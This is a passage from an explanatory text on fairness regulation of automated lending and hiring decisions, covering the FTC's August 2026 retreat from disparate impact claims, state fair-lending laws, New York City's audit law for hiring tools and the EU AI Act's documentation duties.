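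The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced on August 7, 2026, that it would no longer bring disparate impact claims. It will still pursue disparate treatment by lenders, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). The FTC's statement does not override other federal, state or local laws. For example, Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an agency cannot repeal that provision by declining to enforce it.

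The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that disparate impact law "pushes businesses to make race-based decisions in order to avoid liability." This is a real risk if regulators treat a low ratio as proof of wrongdoing. The cheapest way for the lender in the example to raise its adverse impact ratio to 0.8 is to set a lower standard for group B, which is the kind of decision Ferguson objects to. But the three-step test does not require this, because the lender can defend its remaining gap at the second step and has to change only if someone finds an alternative that serves its business need.

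Ferguson's argument is stronger against the search for fairer models, because a firm that picks the model with the smallest racial gap is considering race. Whether that is a race-based decision depends on whether one looks at how the firm chose the model or how the model treats each applicant. A lender that ignored racial gaps would not make race-based decisions in either sense, but it might keep a disparity that it could have removed without giving anything up.

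### What the states have done

Several states have strengthened their own rules. In Illinois, the governor signed a law on July 31, 2026 that covers loans, credit cards, employment and public accommodations starting January 1, 2027.

California has tried to replace some of the lost supervision. Its Fair Lending Examination Act became law on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 801*, 2026). It requires the state's financial regulator to examine certain lenders' mortgage lending for compliance with anti-discrimination law at least once every four years. The regulator must give the lender written findings and make sure the lender corrects any violations. Only the lender, law enforcement and other regulators may see the findings, so rejected applicants will not learn from them how a lender's model treats their group.

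This approach fits the interviews, in which lenders worried more about examinations than lawsuits. But the final law applies only to mortgages, so it would not cover a lender that makes personal loans. It also covers only institutions that the state already examines, which generally excludes nationally chartered banks. An earlier version would have covered nondiscrimination in all lending by the firms concerned, and one before that would have rated how well institutions served their communities and allowed penalties of up to $100,000.

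The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, arguing that it forces lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Ferguson makes largely the same argument. If courts accept it, they could limit state laws as well as federal enforcement.

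In September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance confirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Two months later, California joined other states in opposing a federal investigation of Wells Fargo's programs to help more households of color buy homes (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices*). A national lender may now face a state claim if it does too little about a disparity and a federal investigation if its remedy takes race into account. Its safest response to both is probably to search for a fairer model that applies the same rule to everyone.

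### New York City's hiring law

New York City regulates hiring tools by making employers publish a fairness measure. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to screen candidates with an automated tool only if it was independently audited within the past year. They must also post a summary of the audit results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio, a version of the adverse impact ratio that compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

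For tools that give candidates a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. These shares can differ greatly from the employer's actual selection rates. Suppose the 2,000 people in the lending example were job candidates. The median score is 0.75, and 60% of group A and 30% of group B score above it, so the published ratio is 0.5. But if the employer interviewed everyone with a score of at least 0.75, it would interview 90% of A and 70% of B, a ratio of 0.78. For another employer, the published ratio could be better than the ratio its own cut-off produces.

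The ratio also doesn't account for whether candidates could do the job. As with demographic parity, an employer could improve the ratio by choosing carelessly from one group, and candidates could not tell this from a real improvement.

A rejected candidate could still use a published low ratio as evidence at the first step of a disparate impact case, which gives employers a reason not to publish. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers are usually the first to decide whether theirs do. According to Black and colleagues, research on the law has examined how many employers comply and what weaknesses might explain why it has not been effective. Fair lending examiners could ask to see a lender's tests whether or not the lender thought it had a problem, but New York relies mainly on employers to come forward and on candidates to complain.

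### What the EU AI Act requires companies to document

The European Union's AI Act requires more explanation, but less of it is made public. The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring, hiring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The company that develops such a system, or sells it under its own name, is the provider and must prepare technical documentation. A bank that builds its own credit model is therefore a provider. The table lists four of the required items, with entries the lender in the example might write.

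| What the provider has to describe | Possible entry for the lender |
|---|---|
| What the system is designed to optimise for | Expected profit, counting a default as four times as bad as a repaid loan is good |
| The measures used to test accuracy and possible discriminatory effects | Accuracy, approval rates and true positive rates in each group |
| Expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups | 61.25% overall, 67.5% in A and 55% in B |
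| Why the performance measures suit the system | Accuracy alone would treat both kinds of error as equally costly, so the lender also reports profit |

The first item comes close to requiring providers to state the objective function. A provider that had to write this down would find it harder to change its goal without noticing, as CarCorp did when it shifted from good leads to credit scores. Under the last item, a team that reported only accuracy would have to defend that choice.

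Providers also have to record decisions about trade-offs, but only for the technical choices they make to comply with the Act's own requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The lender might have to explain why it chose a simple model that staff could understand over a slightly more accurate one. It could argue that it does not have to record its decision to put profit ahead of equal approval rates, because the Act does not require equal approval rates.

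The Act doesn't require a particular fairness criterion or set a maximum disparity. Providers must examine their training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable steps to reduce it. A system's accuracy must be appropriate for its purpose, and the instructions for use must state its accuracy and how it was measured. Separate EU laws prohibit indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A court can rule against a practice under those laws even if the provider documented it fully.

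The Act lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity, with safeguards, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. In this respect, developers have more freedom than US lenders think they have. They could use the data to see which groups a model misjudges before trying to correct it.

The documentation goes to regulators on request and does not have to be public. Some organisations, including public bodies and lenders that score individuals' credit, also have to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before they start using it. A city planning another Smart Check would therefore probably have to identify the groups the system might harm and say how the city would respond if things went wrong.

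None of these duties applies to high-risk uses yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that year moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a lender could keep using an old credit model without writing down what it was built to optimise.
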